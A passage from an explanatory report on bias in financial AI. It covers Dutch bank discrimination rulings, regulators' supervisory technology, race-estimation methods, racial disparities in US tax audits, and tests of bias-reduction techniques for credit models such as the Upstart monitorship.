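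Earnest settled without admitting wrongdoing. Besides paying the money, it agreed to set up written policies for its AI models, assess their risks, test them for unfair lending and report on its compliance to the attorney general. The terms were mainly about governance, and the effect on borrowers will depend on what Earnest does when a test shows a gap. (An earlier dispute over the use of education data, at the lender Upstart, led to outside monitoring of its model.)

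In its Goldman investigation, New York looked for unequal results among similar applicants and found none, whereas Massachusetts objected to particular inputs in Earnest's model and to the absence of testing. The same model could therefore pass one investigation and fail the other. Under Massachusetts's approach, Goldman would have needed to show how it had tested its model for bias before anyone complained. Under New York's approach, a lender in Earnest's position might argue that applicants from colleges with different default rates aren't similar.

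### Excluded organisations, frozen balances and closed accounts

Several other Dutch disputes concerned written rules or staff decisions. A man who wanted a business account challenged the online bank Bunq's policy of excluding religious organisations, and the Institute ruled in June 2020 that the policy discriminated on religion, according to FRA's *Database 2012-2024 on Anti-Muslim Hatred*, a collection of cases by the EU's agency for fundamental rights. This was a simple form of de-risking based on a written rule, so the Institute did not need to investigate how a model worked.

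De Volksbank lost a discrimination case before the Institute in August 2024 because it couldn't explain why a payment to the Palestinian territories had failed. Van Praag mentions the ruling only briefly, but it suggests that a bank's burden of proof includes reconstructing what its own systems did. A bank using a model with hundreds of inputs would need to keep records that let it explain each stopped payment.

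Some distinctions by nationality come directly from sanctions law. Since February 2022, EU rules have restricted large deposits by Russian nationals without a residence permit. NL Times' *ING accused of discrimination for verification checks on Russian, Belarusian clients* (2022) reports that ING asked Russian and Belarusian customers with more than €100,000 to prove that they had a valid permit. Without proof, they could still spend money but couldn't receive more or move it between their savings and current accounts. One customer, who had lived and worked in the Netherlands for years, was very troubled that the bank addressed her about an invasion she had nothing to do with.

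The dispute continued in 2025, when a Russian national took ING to Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, after the bank blocked his account. Kifid's *Uitspraak 2025-0565* (2025) records that he had a temporary residence permit and that his previous one had been valid until 23 September 2024. A rule like this needs no machine learning because it compares a nationality and a date with a legal limit. An out-of-date record can therefore matter more than anything the customer has done.

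Transport Online's *ING mag bankrekeningen transportbedrijf beëindigen na vragen over betalingen aan onderaannemers* (September 2026) reports that the Amsterdam court allowed ING to close the accounts of a haulage company and its former director. ING couldn't finish its customer due diligence because it couldn't establish what work the company's subcontractors had done for their payments. The court held that ING didn't have to prove money laundering. The reported reasons concern the company's answers to ING's questions and don't suggest that software decided on the closure.

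The haulier's case shows how much the outcome can depend on the legal question, though it doesn't show bias. In an equal-treatment case, once the Institute has found that a practice burdens one group more, the bank has to justify it. In a dispute over closing an account, the bank may only need to show that it couldn't complete its checks. If a machine-learning model selects a disproportionate number of migrant-owned firms for these checks, some will fail to document old payments, as even honest firms can. A court that looks only at the missing documents could approve every closure without anyone asking how the bank chose which firms to question.

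### What cases can establish, and why there are so few

Individual cases are useful for showing how a system produced an outcome. The Institute could trace Et-Talabi's blocked €100 from the sanctions list through the partial match to an employee's request, and the Massachusetts attorney general could identify a single input. Cases can also establish legal fault, though the finding depends on who decides the case and what they ask. In January 2023, Kifid rejected a claim that Rabobank was engaging in ethnic profiling (Kifid's *Uitspraak Geschillencommissie Financiële Dienstverlening nr. 2023-0049* (2023)), 18 months before ING lost at the Institute.

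No case shows how often such bias occurs. The Institute found that name screening burdened a large group, but it had no count of the people affected and did not need one. The New York investigation came closest, with nearly 400,000 applicants, but it covered only one card in one state over a short period. Settlements show even less about frequency, because they end disputes before a court has tested the allegations.

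The cases that reach a ruling are also unusual. Et-Talabi and Busser-Mohamed could guess what had triggered the check because each had written a relative's name in the payment description and the bank then asked about that person. Heinemeier Hansson could compare his limit with his wife's. When a model raises a customer's score by combining her age, payment habits and contacts, she has no such clue. Rulings therefore probably overrepresent name matching and written policies relative to learned models. In the Dutch disputes, the known causes were lists, written rules and staff decisions.

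Complaints can take a long time and cost a lot compared with the sums at stake. Et-Talabi waited 22 months from his €100 transfer to a ruling. The Digital Freedom Fund's €40,000 for three complaints comes to about €13,000 each. The two customers in the Rabobank case lost their complaint after waiting more than 16 months for a decision.

A customer who wins may still be unable to enforce the result. The Institute's rulings don't bind banks. However, courts must take them into account, and 80% of the organisations it rules against take some action in response, according to a letter from the finance minister in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. The Russian customer who went to Kifid chose non-binding advice, so neither he nor ING could hold the other to the outcome.

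Dutch authorities start few cases themselves. According to the minister's letter, the Institute investigates at a complainant's written request, and DNB's explicit mandate doesn't include discrimination. American investigators had more power, since New York's regulator could obtain Goldman's data on every applicant in the state. Dutch customers would need similar data to find out whether people whose payments went through without questions had different kinds of names from their own.

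## Bias in the regulators' own tools

Financial authorities can demand records from every bank they supervise, so they can obtain the data that Dutch customers lack. They have begun to analyse these records with AI tools, known as suptech (short for supervisory technology). Bias in an authority's tools could affect customers of many banks at once.

### What authorities use AI for

Supervisors have too few staff to examine everything a bank does. Under risk-based supervision, the standard approach for about two decades, they concentrate on the firms and activities they consider riskiest. In the World Bank paper *AI for Risk-Based Supervision* (2025), Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues think AI can help supervisors most by finding those risks. One central bank has an AI agent that picks out the high-risk areas of a supervised firm and suggests next steps to analysts. It cut review time from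 a week to less than a day, according to Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global.

The widest survey is the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, by the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions, which covers 148 authorities in 105 countries. Resch (2026), who works for Digital Transformation Solutions, reports in *Weekend Reading* that 53% of the authorities use suptech to supervise banks' money-laundering checks and 51% use it for consumer protection. About 42% use consumer complaints as data, and 23% use AI to read large amounts of text, including complaints.

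Of 390 supervisory technology (suptech) tools in a catalogue that Fernández and colleagues analysed, 304 involve AI. Most regulators' tools assess firms or products. France's banking and insurance supervisor, for example, ranks life-insurance products by complexity. A South Korean system comes much closer to screening individual customers. About 130 financial institutions jointly train its model to detect phone scams. If that model learned to flag a group's ordinary payments as suspicious, all the institutions using it could make the same mistake.

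Many authorities are still only experimenting with AI. In another Cambridge survey, 40% of 130 regulators were exploring AI and 2% had reached the most advanced stage (FStech, *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*). Tools for supervising money-laundering checks seem to be further along. The EBA surveyed EU authorities about them in November 2024 (A&O Shearman, *EBA reports on the use of SupTech tools in AML/CFT supervision*, 2025), and nearly half of the tools it identified were already in live use (Cambridge SupTech Lab, *The SupTech Pulse*).

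Financial intelligence units use software to sort reports about people, as the Dutch unit does when it matches them with investigators' files.

### How an authority's model reaches customers

A model affects a customer directly when it moves a report about her up the queue. Suppose Awa sends money to Senegal, her bank reports the transfers, and the intelligence unit's model puts the report among the few that analysts will read. The analysts may combine the report with other records and pass it to the police. Awa can't challenge the score, because nobody is allowed to tell her that the report exists.

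Sorting complaints with AI can also harm people directly. If a supervisor trains a model on past complaints that led to action, the model may rank long, well-documented letters in fluent Dutch higher. A mosque treasurer who writes three awkward sentences about a blocked account would then wait longer for someone to read them.

A supervisor's tool can also cause bias indirectly, by changing how banks screen customers. A supervisor might use a model that compares how many suspicious transaction reports each bank files per thousand customers, and send inspectors to the banks with the fewest. The model can't distinguish a bank that files few reports because it investigates carefully from a negligent one. In the earlier example, a bank gained by checking anyone whose chance of being a launderer was above 1 in 2,000. If closer attention from inspectors doubles the cost of missing a launderer, that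 threshold falls to 1 in 4,000. More people with cash income or relatives abroad then have to answer questions, even though the supervisor's model has no data on any customer.

DNB's repair programmes had a similar effect without AI. A model could make the pressure more constant, since it can rerank every bank whenever new figures arrive. It could also encourage de-risking. If the ranking counts payments to high-risk countries against a bank, the bank can quickly lower its risk ranking by closing migrants' accounts.

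### From banks' reports to an intelligence unit's model

Bias in banks' reports carries over to an intelligence unit even if the unit treats every report alike. In the earlier example, banks report 10,000 of their million customers. Of those reported, 6,180 are among the 300,000 customers with foreign-sounding surnames, although laundering is no more common in that group. About 1.79% of innocent customers with foreign-sounding surnames are reported, compared with 0.27% of other innocent customers, a ratio of 6.5. If the unit reads a random tenth of the reports, innocent customers with foreign-sounding surnames are still 6.5 times as likely as the others to have a report about them read.

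A model could widen the gap if it used the number of earlier reports about a person, which is a natural input. Suppose that banks repeat this pattern the next year, and that a report in one year doesn't change a person's chance of a report in the next. About 96 innocent people with foreign-sounding surnames will then have reports in both years, compared with about 5 in the much larger group with other surnames. That makes innocent people with foreign-sounding surnames 43 times as likely to have reports in both years, which is roughly the square of the one-year ratio of 6.5. In practice, habits that prompt one report will often prompt another, which makes repeat reports more common in both groups and brings the ratio back towards 6.5.

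But a model could also correct the banks' bias. In this example, 13% of the reports about people with foreign-sounding surnames are right, compared with 50% of those about other people. If analysts checked a random sample of reports and recorded which ones were right, a model trained on their findings would learn to rate the kinds of report that are usually wrong as less reliable. The Dutch unit couldn't yet train such a model because it doesn't record which reports its analysts have read.

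### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American regulators have used a statistical tool whose errors researchers can measure. US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants for loans other than mortgages about their race. A regulator who wants to know whether Black borrowers pay more for car loans therefore has to estimate who is Black. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address:

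P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s a surname and g a place. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that place. The denominator sums over all groups so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose, with invented figures and only two groups, that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. A borrower with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.005% of all white Americans. Multiplying the surname share by the area share gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for Black and 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003 for white, so the borrower's probability of being Black is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.003), or 80%. If he lived in an area with 0.005% of Black Americans and 0.02% of white Americans, the probability would be 14%.

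A newer version also multiplies by the share of each group that has the person's first name. If 0.2% of Black people and 0.05% of white people share the borrower's first name, the estimated probability that he is Black rises from 80% to 94% in the first area.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that this assumption is often false, for instance because relatives with the same surname live near each other.

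In its 2013 case against the car-loan company Ally, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, relied on a statistical model to guess borrowers' race. Car dealers, not a model, had set the disputed mark-ups on interest rates. Ally had to pay $98 million, and related cases against other lenders followed until 2016. Critics, including some in Congress, questioned whether such guesses could support penalties of that size.

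### How the estimate distorts a gap

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why such estimates can go wrong, using an example of two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. In the rich one, 70 applicants belong to an advantaged group and 30 to a disadvantaged group. In the poor one, the numbers are reversed. An investigator who knows only the applicants' addresses can assign everybody to the majority group of their neighbourhood, or she can use weights, counting each applicant in the rich neighbourhood as 70% advantaged and 30% disadvantaged.

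The table shows the gap in approval rates between the groups, in percentage points. The first two lending policies are from Chen and colleagues, and the third is invented.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Estimate by majority group | Estimate by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approves 70% of the advantaged and 80% of the disadvantaged in the rich neighbourhood, 20% and 30% in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18 |
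| Approves 90% of the advantaged and 50% of the disadvantaged in both neighbourhoods | 40 | 16 | 6 |

Under the first policy, the investigator counts 30 approved applicants from the disadvantaged group as advantaged, and 30 refused applicants from the advantaged group as disadvantaged. Both mistakes widen the gap. Under the third policy, the same kind of mistake puts favoured and disfavoured people in each estimated group, which hides most of the difference. So the method can greatly exaggerate a gap that comes from where people live, while understating the gap at a lender like the third, which treats neighbours differently because of race. This is disparate treatment, the clearest breach of the law.

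Weights measure the gap correctly if the lender treats neighbours alike, as under the first policy, but understate it if the lender favours the advantaged group within neighbourhoods.

Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded applicants' stated race. They estimated race from address alone. Assigning people to groups overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. The amount of overstatement depended heavily on how sure the investigator had to be before assigning someone to a group. A 90% cut-off left out 63% of the applicants, while a 50% cut-off left out only 6.5%. The lower cut-off also gave a smaller error, but only because two opposite errors partly cancelled out, so lowering the cut-off isn't a reliable remedy.

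Using surnames and first names to estimate race doesn't solve the problem. Xin and colleagues tested this on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race when registering. The method labelled 65% of the Black voters as Black and 32% as white. They then matched the voters with average car-insurance premiums for their postcode, age group and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by stated race, but $3.42 higher by estimated race. For Hispanic voters, the estimated gap was slightly too low, at $3.32 instead of $3.55.

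Mislabelling alone would have cut the Black–white gap to $1.71, because it puts white voters with lower premiums in the "Black" group. The estimate rose instead because the mistakes vary with postcodes' racial make-up and income, which are also related to premiums. The test used premiums for one standard driver, so race could affect them only through postcode, age and sex. The error might be different for a lender that looks at each borrower's own finances.

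*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) concludes that proxies for a protected class usually aren't enough to determine the true gap between groups. At best, an investigator can calculate a range that contains it.

The method remains in use despite these findings. Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and a circular from New York's insurance regulator both contemplate inferring customers' race statistically. The prominent car-loan cases that Xin and colleagues list ended in 2016, but the US tax authority now estimates taxpayers' race in much the same way to check its own audits.

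### The closest measured parallel: American tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a tax authority and doesn't supervise banks, but like a financial intelligence unit, it has records on millions of people, can examine very few of them and relies on software to choose. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), from Stanford and other universities, the IRS and the Treasury, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for 2014. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, compared with an audit rate of 0.54% for the whole population.

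The result is a range for the true gap because the IRS doesn't record race and the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. The range depends on assumptions, which they checked on taxpayers whose stated race appeared in other official records. Without these assumptions, the range would have been too wide to show even which group the IRS audited more.

Most of the gap in audit rates came from the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. Black claimants of the credit were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants. According to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*, Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and faced 43% of the audits.

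The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so differences in underpayment don't explain the gap in audit rates. The selection software didn't receive anyone's race, and Elzayn and colleagues think disparate treatment is unlikely. Much of the gap arose because the IRS designed its software to find wrongly claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax.

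In a hypothetical example, one taxpayer claims a $3,000 credit for a nephew who didn't live with her for long enough. Another hides most of his business income, so he appears poor enough for the same credit and also avoids $9,000 in income tax. Software that looks for wrongly claimed credits treats them alike, but software that looks for all unpaid tax gives the businessman four times as much weight. Among people who claimed the credit, those who hid the most tax were disproportionately not Black, while Black claimants more often broke the complicated rules on claiming children.

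The researchers tested this explanation with nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which showed how much tax people had underreported whether or not the software would have picked them. In simulations, a model built to find wrongly claimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, and one built to find total unpaid tax selected them less often. The second model also found more unpaid tax from the same number of audits, though each audit cost more. So the IRS could have reduced the gap and detected more underpayment by paying for harder audits.

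The audit process could also make the software's choices look better than they were. The IRS judges its selection partly by the share of audits that bring in no extra money, which it wants to keep low. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that when a taxpayer doesn't answer the IRS's letters, the agency closes the audit with a change in its favour and counts it as a success. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to answer. If the IRS plans future audits from past results, it could therefore send more letters to people who don't reply, whether or not they owe anything. Dutch banks similarly report customers who stop answering questions.

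### What the tax authority changed

The IRS accepted the general findings. In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee, Commissioner Daniel Werfel promised far fewer audits by mail of the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits, and said the agency had changed how its risk score used information about where children live (IRS, 2023). *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA, 2025), reports that the responsible division started 86,521 audits of the credit that year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before.

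This cut reduces the burden on Black taxpayers but doesn't necessarily make selection fairer. According to research that GAO cites, audits of the credit accounted for 78% of the overall racial gap. Halving them would remove about two-fifths of that gap, all else equal, but a Black claimant would still be about three times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant.

Fairer selection depends on the software. The old system combined written rules with scoring models, and GAO found that some of its risk scores differed by sex and dated from 2001. The IRS introduced a new scoring model for 2024 and planned trials of two machine-learning models. One would be compared with the old rules for checking credits. The trial of the other, which examines business expenses, would test Elzayn and colleagues' finding about complicated returns.

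Better data may help too. To check whether a child belongs on a tax return, the IRS uses records that link children to their parents. Social Security numbers were missing from these records more often for Black and Hispanic fathers, and the IRS thinks this probably raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers. It has filled many of the gaps, but these fathers' numbers are still missing more often.

TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap and hadn't decided how to use its results. IRS officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of underpayment should face similar audit risk, but it was unclear how they would measure underpayment by race. The agency agreed to monitor each year whom it audits. All six of GAO's recommendations were still open after the IRS's January 2025 updates, including one to write guidance on looking for algorithmic bias. Funding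 may also be a problem, since GAO reported in 2026 that later laws had withdrawn or blocked about two-thirds of the extra money Congress gave the IRS in 2022.

An intelligence unit that adopts a ranking model will face the same choice of target. A model that ranks reports by how likely they are to end in a conviction may favour simple cash cases, while one that ranks them by the sums involved may favour company structures. The tax study doesn't show which would burden migrants more, and finding out would require something like the IRS's random audits.

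### How few authorities check

The *State of SupTech Report 2025* also covers how authorities govern their AI. Resch, in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*, reports that 37% of the 148 respondents had no formal governance or ethical framework for it. Only 6%, about nine authorities, regularly audited their systems for ethical problems, and 5% published reports on how AI affects their decisions. Twelve authorities (8.1%) said the risk of bias or discrimination held back their use of AI.

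The question was about barriers, so some of the 92% of authorities that didn't cite bias may still worry about it, and others may never have looked for it. Some respondents had no AI to audit, but even among the 67% that were deploying, piloting or exploring AI, fewer than one in ten carried out regular audits. According to Resch, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is stricter and requires an independent evaluation of every use of AI before it starts.

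The results were less bleak for a different question in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2026 survey. According to CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, 59% of financial authorities don't monitor AI for discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias, compared with 65% of financial firms. Up to 41% of authorities therefore do some monitoring, which may range from formal tests to an occasional look at the results.

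Both surveys record what authorities say about their own procedures, and neither tested a tool. Almost nothing is public about bias in the systems that financial supervisors and intelligence units run. No figure seems to have been published for how often any of these systems wrongly singles out people of different nationalities, religions or ethnic origins. The tax study could produce such figures because the government gave the researchers individual tax records, and two of its authors worked for the IRS and the Treasury.

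## Tests of ways to reduce bias

The American tax study found that audit software could select fewer Black taxpayers and find more unpaid tax if its designers gave it a different target. Lenders trying to reduce bias usually still train the model to predict default, but change how it learns or how they use its scores. Most published tests of these methods concern credit.

### How the repairs work

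Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose a lender's records cover 800 borrowers from group 1, of whom 80 defaulted, and 200 from group 2, of whom 60 defaulted. Overall, 14% defaulted. If group and default were unrelated, 28 people in group 2 would have defaulted instead of 60, so the lender gives each of those 60 cases a weight of 28/60, or 0.47. The general formula is

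weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

The 140 good borrowers in group 2 each get a weight of 1.23. In group 1, defaulters get a weight of 1.4 and good borrowers 0.96. In the weighted data, 14% of each group default, so inferring who belongs to group 2 does little to help a model predict default.

A fairness penalty adds a term to the prediction error that training minimises. The total becomes error + λ × gap, where the gap is the difference between groups and λ is a number the lender chooses. A higher λ narrows the gap but increases errors. Adversarial debiasing replaces the penalty with a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict each applicant's group from the first model's output. Training adjusts the first model to predict default accurately while making the adversary's predictions less accurate.

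Other methods leave the model unchanged and adjust decisions near the threshold. A lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10% might treat predicted risks between 8% and 12% as borderline. Within that range, it would approve applicants from the disadvantaged group and refuse the others.

A lender can also remove a proxy or make it less informative. Length of credit history partly reveals age, for example, so some lenders treat every history of more than ten years as ten years. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and suppliers in American lending. Most of those who described a repair used "drop-one" analysis, which means removing one input, retraining the model and checking the gap, then repeating this with the next input. Many of them thought this no longer worked on complex models, in which the remaining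 inputs can jointly carry the same information. Removing an input can also make bias worse. *A Distributionally Robust Optimisation Approach to Fair Credit Scoring* (2024) cites a credit study in which leaving out gender increased the bias against women.

Finally, a lender can train many models and, from those that predict about equally well, choose the one that treats groups most equally. Suppose 20 creditworthy people apply, ten from each of two groups, and two models each wrongly refuse four of them. Both models are 80% accurate, but if one refuses four people from the same group and the other refuses two from each, only the first treats the groups differently. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives are common, so a lender that makes some effort can almost certainly find a model less discriminatory than its current one.

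Lenders vary widely in how hard they search for fairer models. A few of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described training thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others worked at firms that accepted no loss of performance.

### What the repairs cost

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested reweighting, adversarial debiasing and threshold adjustment on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. The default rate within twelve months was 15.2%.

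He measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who doesn't default. One AUC point is 0.01. He measured inequality by the approval ratio, which divides the approval rate of a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnicity and social position, by that of the comparison group.

None of the ordinary models used protected characteristics. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and an approval ratio of 0.67, so if the lender approved 60% of the comparison group, it would approve 40% of the disadvantaged group. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but its ratio was 0.58, so the lender would approve only 35% of the disadvantaged group. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85, which would increase that share to 51%, and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing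 gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765.

The model with the adversary was 2.7 points less accurate than the ordinary neural network but 3.1 points more accurate than the ordinary logistic regression. A lender still using logistic regression could therefore narrow the gap and gain accuracy by switching to the model with the adversary, while a lender already using the neural network would lose some accuracy.

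These results come from past applications to a single lender, and other tests have found both smaller and larger losses of accuracy. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) trained many models on public datasets. In almost every case, the most and least accurate models were less than 5% apart, while the gap between groups varied much more. The main exception was a set of random forests trained on American mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

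Accuracy fell further in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues removed gender and nationality from a lending model, and its accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 84.5%. They had data on only 528 people, who had played an investment game for small sums, so the result is weak evidence about real loans. They removed the two inputs only because standard debiasing software had failed to protect gender and nationality at the same time. American lenders have the same difficulty with more groups, because a change that helps one group can hurt another. One engineer told Black and colleagues that these lenders must check a grid of two by seven demographic groups.

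Searching thousands of models for the one with the most equal approval rates can also make the chosen model look fairer than it is. If a lender approves 40% of 1,000 minority applicants in the test data, chance alone typically moves that rate by about 1.5 percentage points either way. The model that looks most equal will tend to be one whose result was partly due to chance, so part of its advantage will disappear with new applicants. Testing it on fresh data shows how much.

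### Repairs that pull in opposite directions

A low approval ratio doesn't prove discrimination. France's banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination, and stresses that deciding whether a disparity is discrimination requires judging its context. Lenders therefore have to decide what to correct, since no imperfect score can meet every standard of fairness when groups default at different rates.

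Coots and colleagues audited an American lending platform and found that it earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. They rebuilt the platform's risk model from the same inputs and found that it underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's.

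Adding race and gender corrected both errors and raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.665 to 0.667. The corrected model would lower Black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points, raise Black borrowers' interest rates by 0.8 points, and raise women's approval rate by 1.5 points. Alcarva's repairs aimed at similar approval rates, whereas this one aims at accurate prices for each group, so applying both to Black applicants here would have opposing effects.

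### The Upstart monitorship

The fullest public test of a way to reduce bias at a working lender was at Upstart, an American platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model uses information about applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges with mostly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as a neutral monitor.

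Before the tests began, Upstart replaced one proxy. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that minority-serving colleges, as a group, counted the same as other colleges.

The monitors found no evidence that any single input worked as a close proxy for race, although their method couldn't detect proxies that the model formed by combining inputs. They did find that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate, which under their method triggered a search for alternatives. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two of the models they found with Upstart's own:

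| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score (higher is worse) | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Models 2 and 4 both raised the approval ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought the ratio to at least 0.90 for every group. The monitors favoured Model 2, which predicted default as well as Upstart's model. Upstart's error score also covers early repayment, which costs investors interest. The profit figures probably overstate the cost, because the calculation assumed that Upstart's existing predictions were exactly right, although its model tended to predict too many defaults. The calculation also left out refused applicants who would have repaid.

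Upstart and the monitors disagreed over how much higher an alternative model's error may be than the current model's. For example, if the current model's error is 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 on five batches of loans, and an alternative's is 5 points higher on every batch, Upstart would compare the models batch by batch and conclude that the alternative is worse. The monitors calculated how far the current model's average error might differ by chance, about 7 points either way in this example, and accepted any alternative within that range. At Upstart the range was 10 points, or about 5 with more batches, so Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed.

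Upstart has the better statistical argument, since a difference that recurs in every batch isn't due to chance. A steady loss also accumulates over many loans, while random swings tend to cancel out. The monitors made the practical argument that a lender willing to use a model whose performance may vary by 10 points can't easily call a loss of 4.8 points unworkable. According to the people Black and colleagues interviewed, some lenders let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet reject a fairer model over a much smaller loss.

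The monitors also tested whether the loss of accuracy would last. They trained a model like Upstart's and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five batches. This supports their view that small differences in accuracy during development may matter little once a model is in use, though they had used data from after 2018 to decide which inputs to drop.

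Upstart updated its model before the monitors had finished, so instead of formally recommending Model 2, they asked Upstart to apply their method to later versions. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio falls below 0.90. Upstart rejected the recommendation on acceptable accuracy, arguing that its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible, and the monitorship ended without agreement on that point.

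Upstart developed its own method, based on adversarial debiasing, but planned to use it for unequal approvals only when the ratio of approval rates fell below 0.80. It said the method could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitors did not verify this. They warned that a lender will rarely adopt an alternative model if it requires the alternative to perform as well as its existing one, because it has already tuned the existing model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure. They said testing could then become "window-dressing".

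### Using protected data to remove bias

Most of these methods require data on the characteristic that lenders must legally ignore. The risk of a disparate treatment claim depends partly on when the lender uses the data. Adjusting decisions near the threshold carries the most risk, because two people with the same score get different decisions depending on their group. Reweighting and adversarial debiasing use group data only in training, so the finished model gives identical files identical scores. When searching for a less biased model, the lender can limit its use of group data to comparing models it has already trained.

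Many American lenders avoid all but the last of these methods. Black and colleagues found that lenders often keep data on race away from model builders, and sometimes withhold the test results too. One engineer described builders who were told only that they had to change a model, not what was wrong with it. Another institution gives its builders a tool that estimates the racial gap but limits how often they may run it, because 150 runs would in effect give them access to the racial data.

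Black and colleagues think a careful legal review would clear more of these methods than lenders suppose. Either way, lenders' caution may leave bias in place, since the interviewees mostly believed that newer methods were necessary to reduce it in complex models.

Outside mortgages, lenders also have to use estimates of applicants' race to correct bias in their models, so reweighting adjusts the cases of some people who aren't Black and misses some who are. A lender may then report that it has closed the gap between the estimated groups when part of the gap between the actual groups remains. Most lenders have no usable estimates of disability or national origin.

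### When the data change or the outcomes are missing

A lender fits a repair to a particular set of data. The weights in the earlier example depend on the two groups' past default rates, so they will be wrong if a recession hits one group harder. The approval ratio also depends on the cut-off. Upstart's partners use different cut-offs and prices, and the monitors cautioned that the size of any improvement would vary with them. Their test on 2019 loans compared only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the smaller gap between groups lasted. A lender has to test both accuracy and the gap again with every new version of its model.

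Methods for reducing bias can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders can estimate this, a practice called reject inference. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a dispute over whether these estimates improve models moderately or only by luck.

The problem is worse for money laundering, where banks lack confirmed outcomes even for most of the people they report. In the earlier example, analysts report 150 of 1,000 alerts from one group and 300 of 1,000 from another, although laundering is equally common in both. Reweighting would remove this unfair difference by making the share of reports 22.5% in each group. But the model would still learn from hundreds of mistaken reports, so it might keep flagging cash from weddings in either group. If laundering were actually more common in one group, the same weights would hide a true difference, and the bank couldn't tell which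 situation it was in.

Biased labels also make an effective fix look worse than it is, because a model that stops copying past mistakes is scored as less accurate. Any trade-off between accuracy and fairness that a bank measures on such labels is therefore partly a result of the bias in them. The simulated evidence for a trade-off has weaknesses too. Only checks on a random sample of customers would show how much accuracy is really lost.

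Bias is easier to reduce in sanctions screening, because staff can usually determine whether a customer is the listed person. In Huyut's test, the fixed rule on birth dates removed most needless referrals without needing data on ethnicity.

### What human review adds

Banks often answer worries about bias by pointing out that an employee makes the final decision. This reduces bias only if the employee notices the model's mistakes and corrects them without adding her own.

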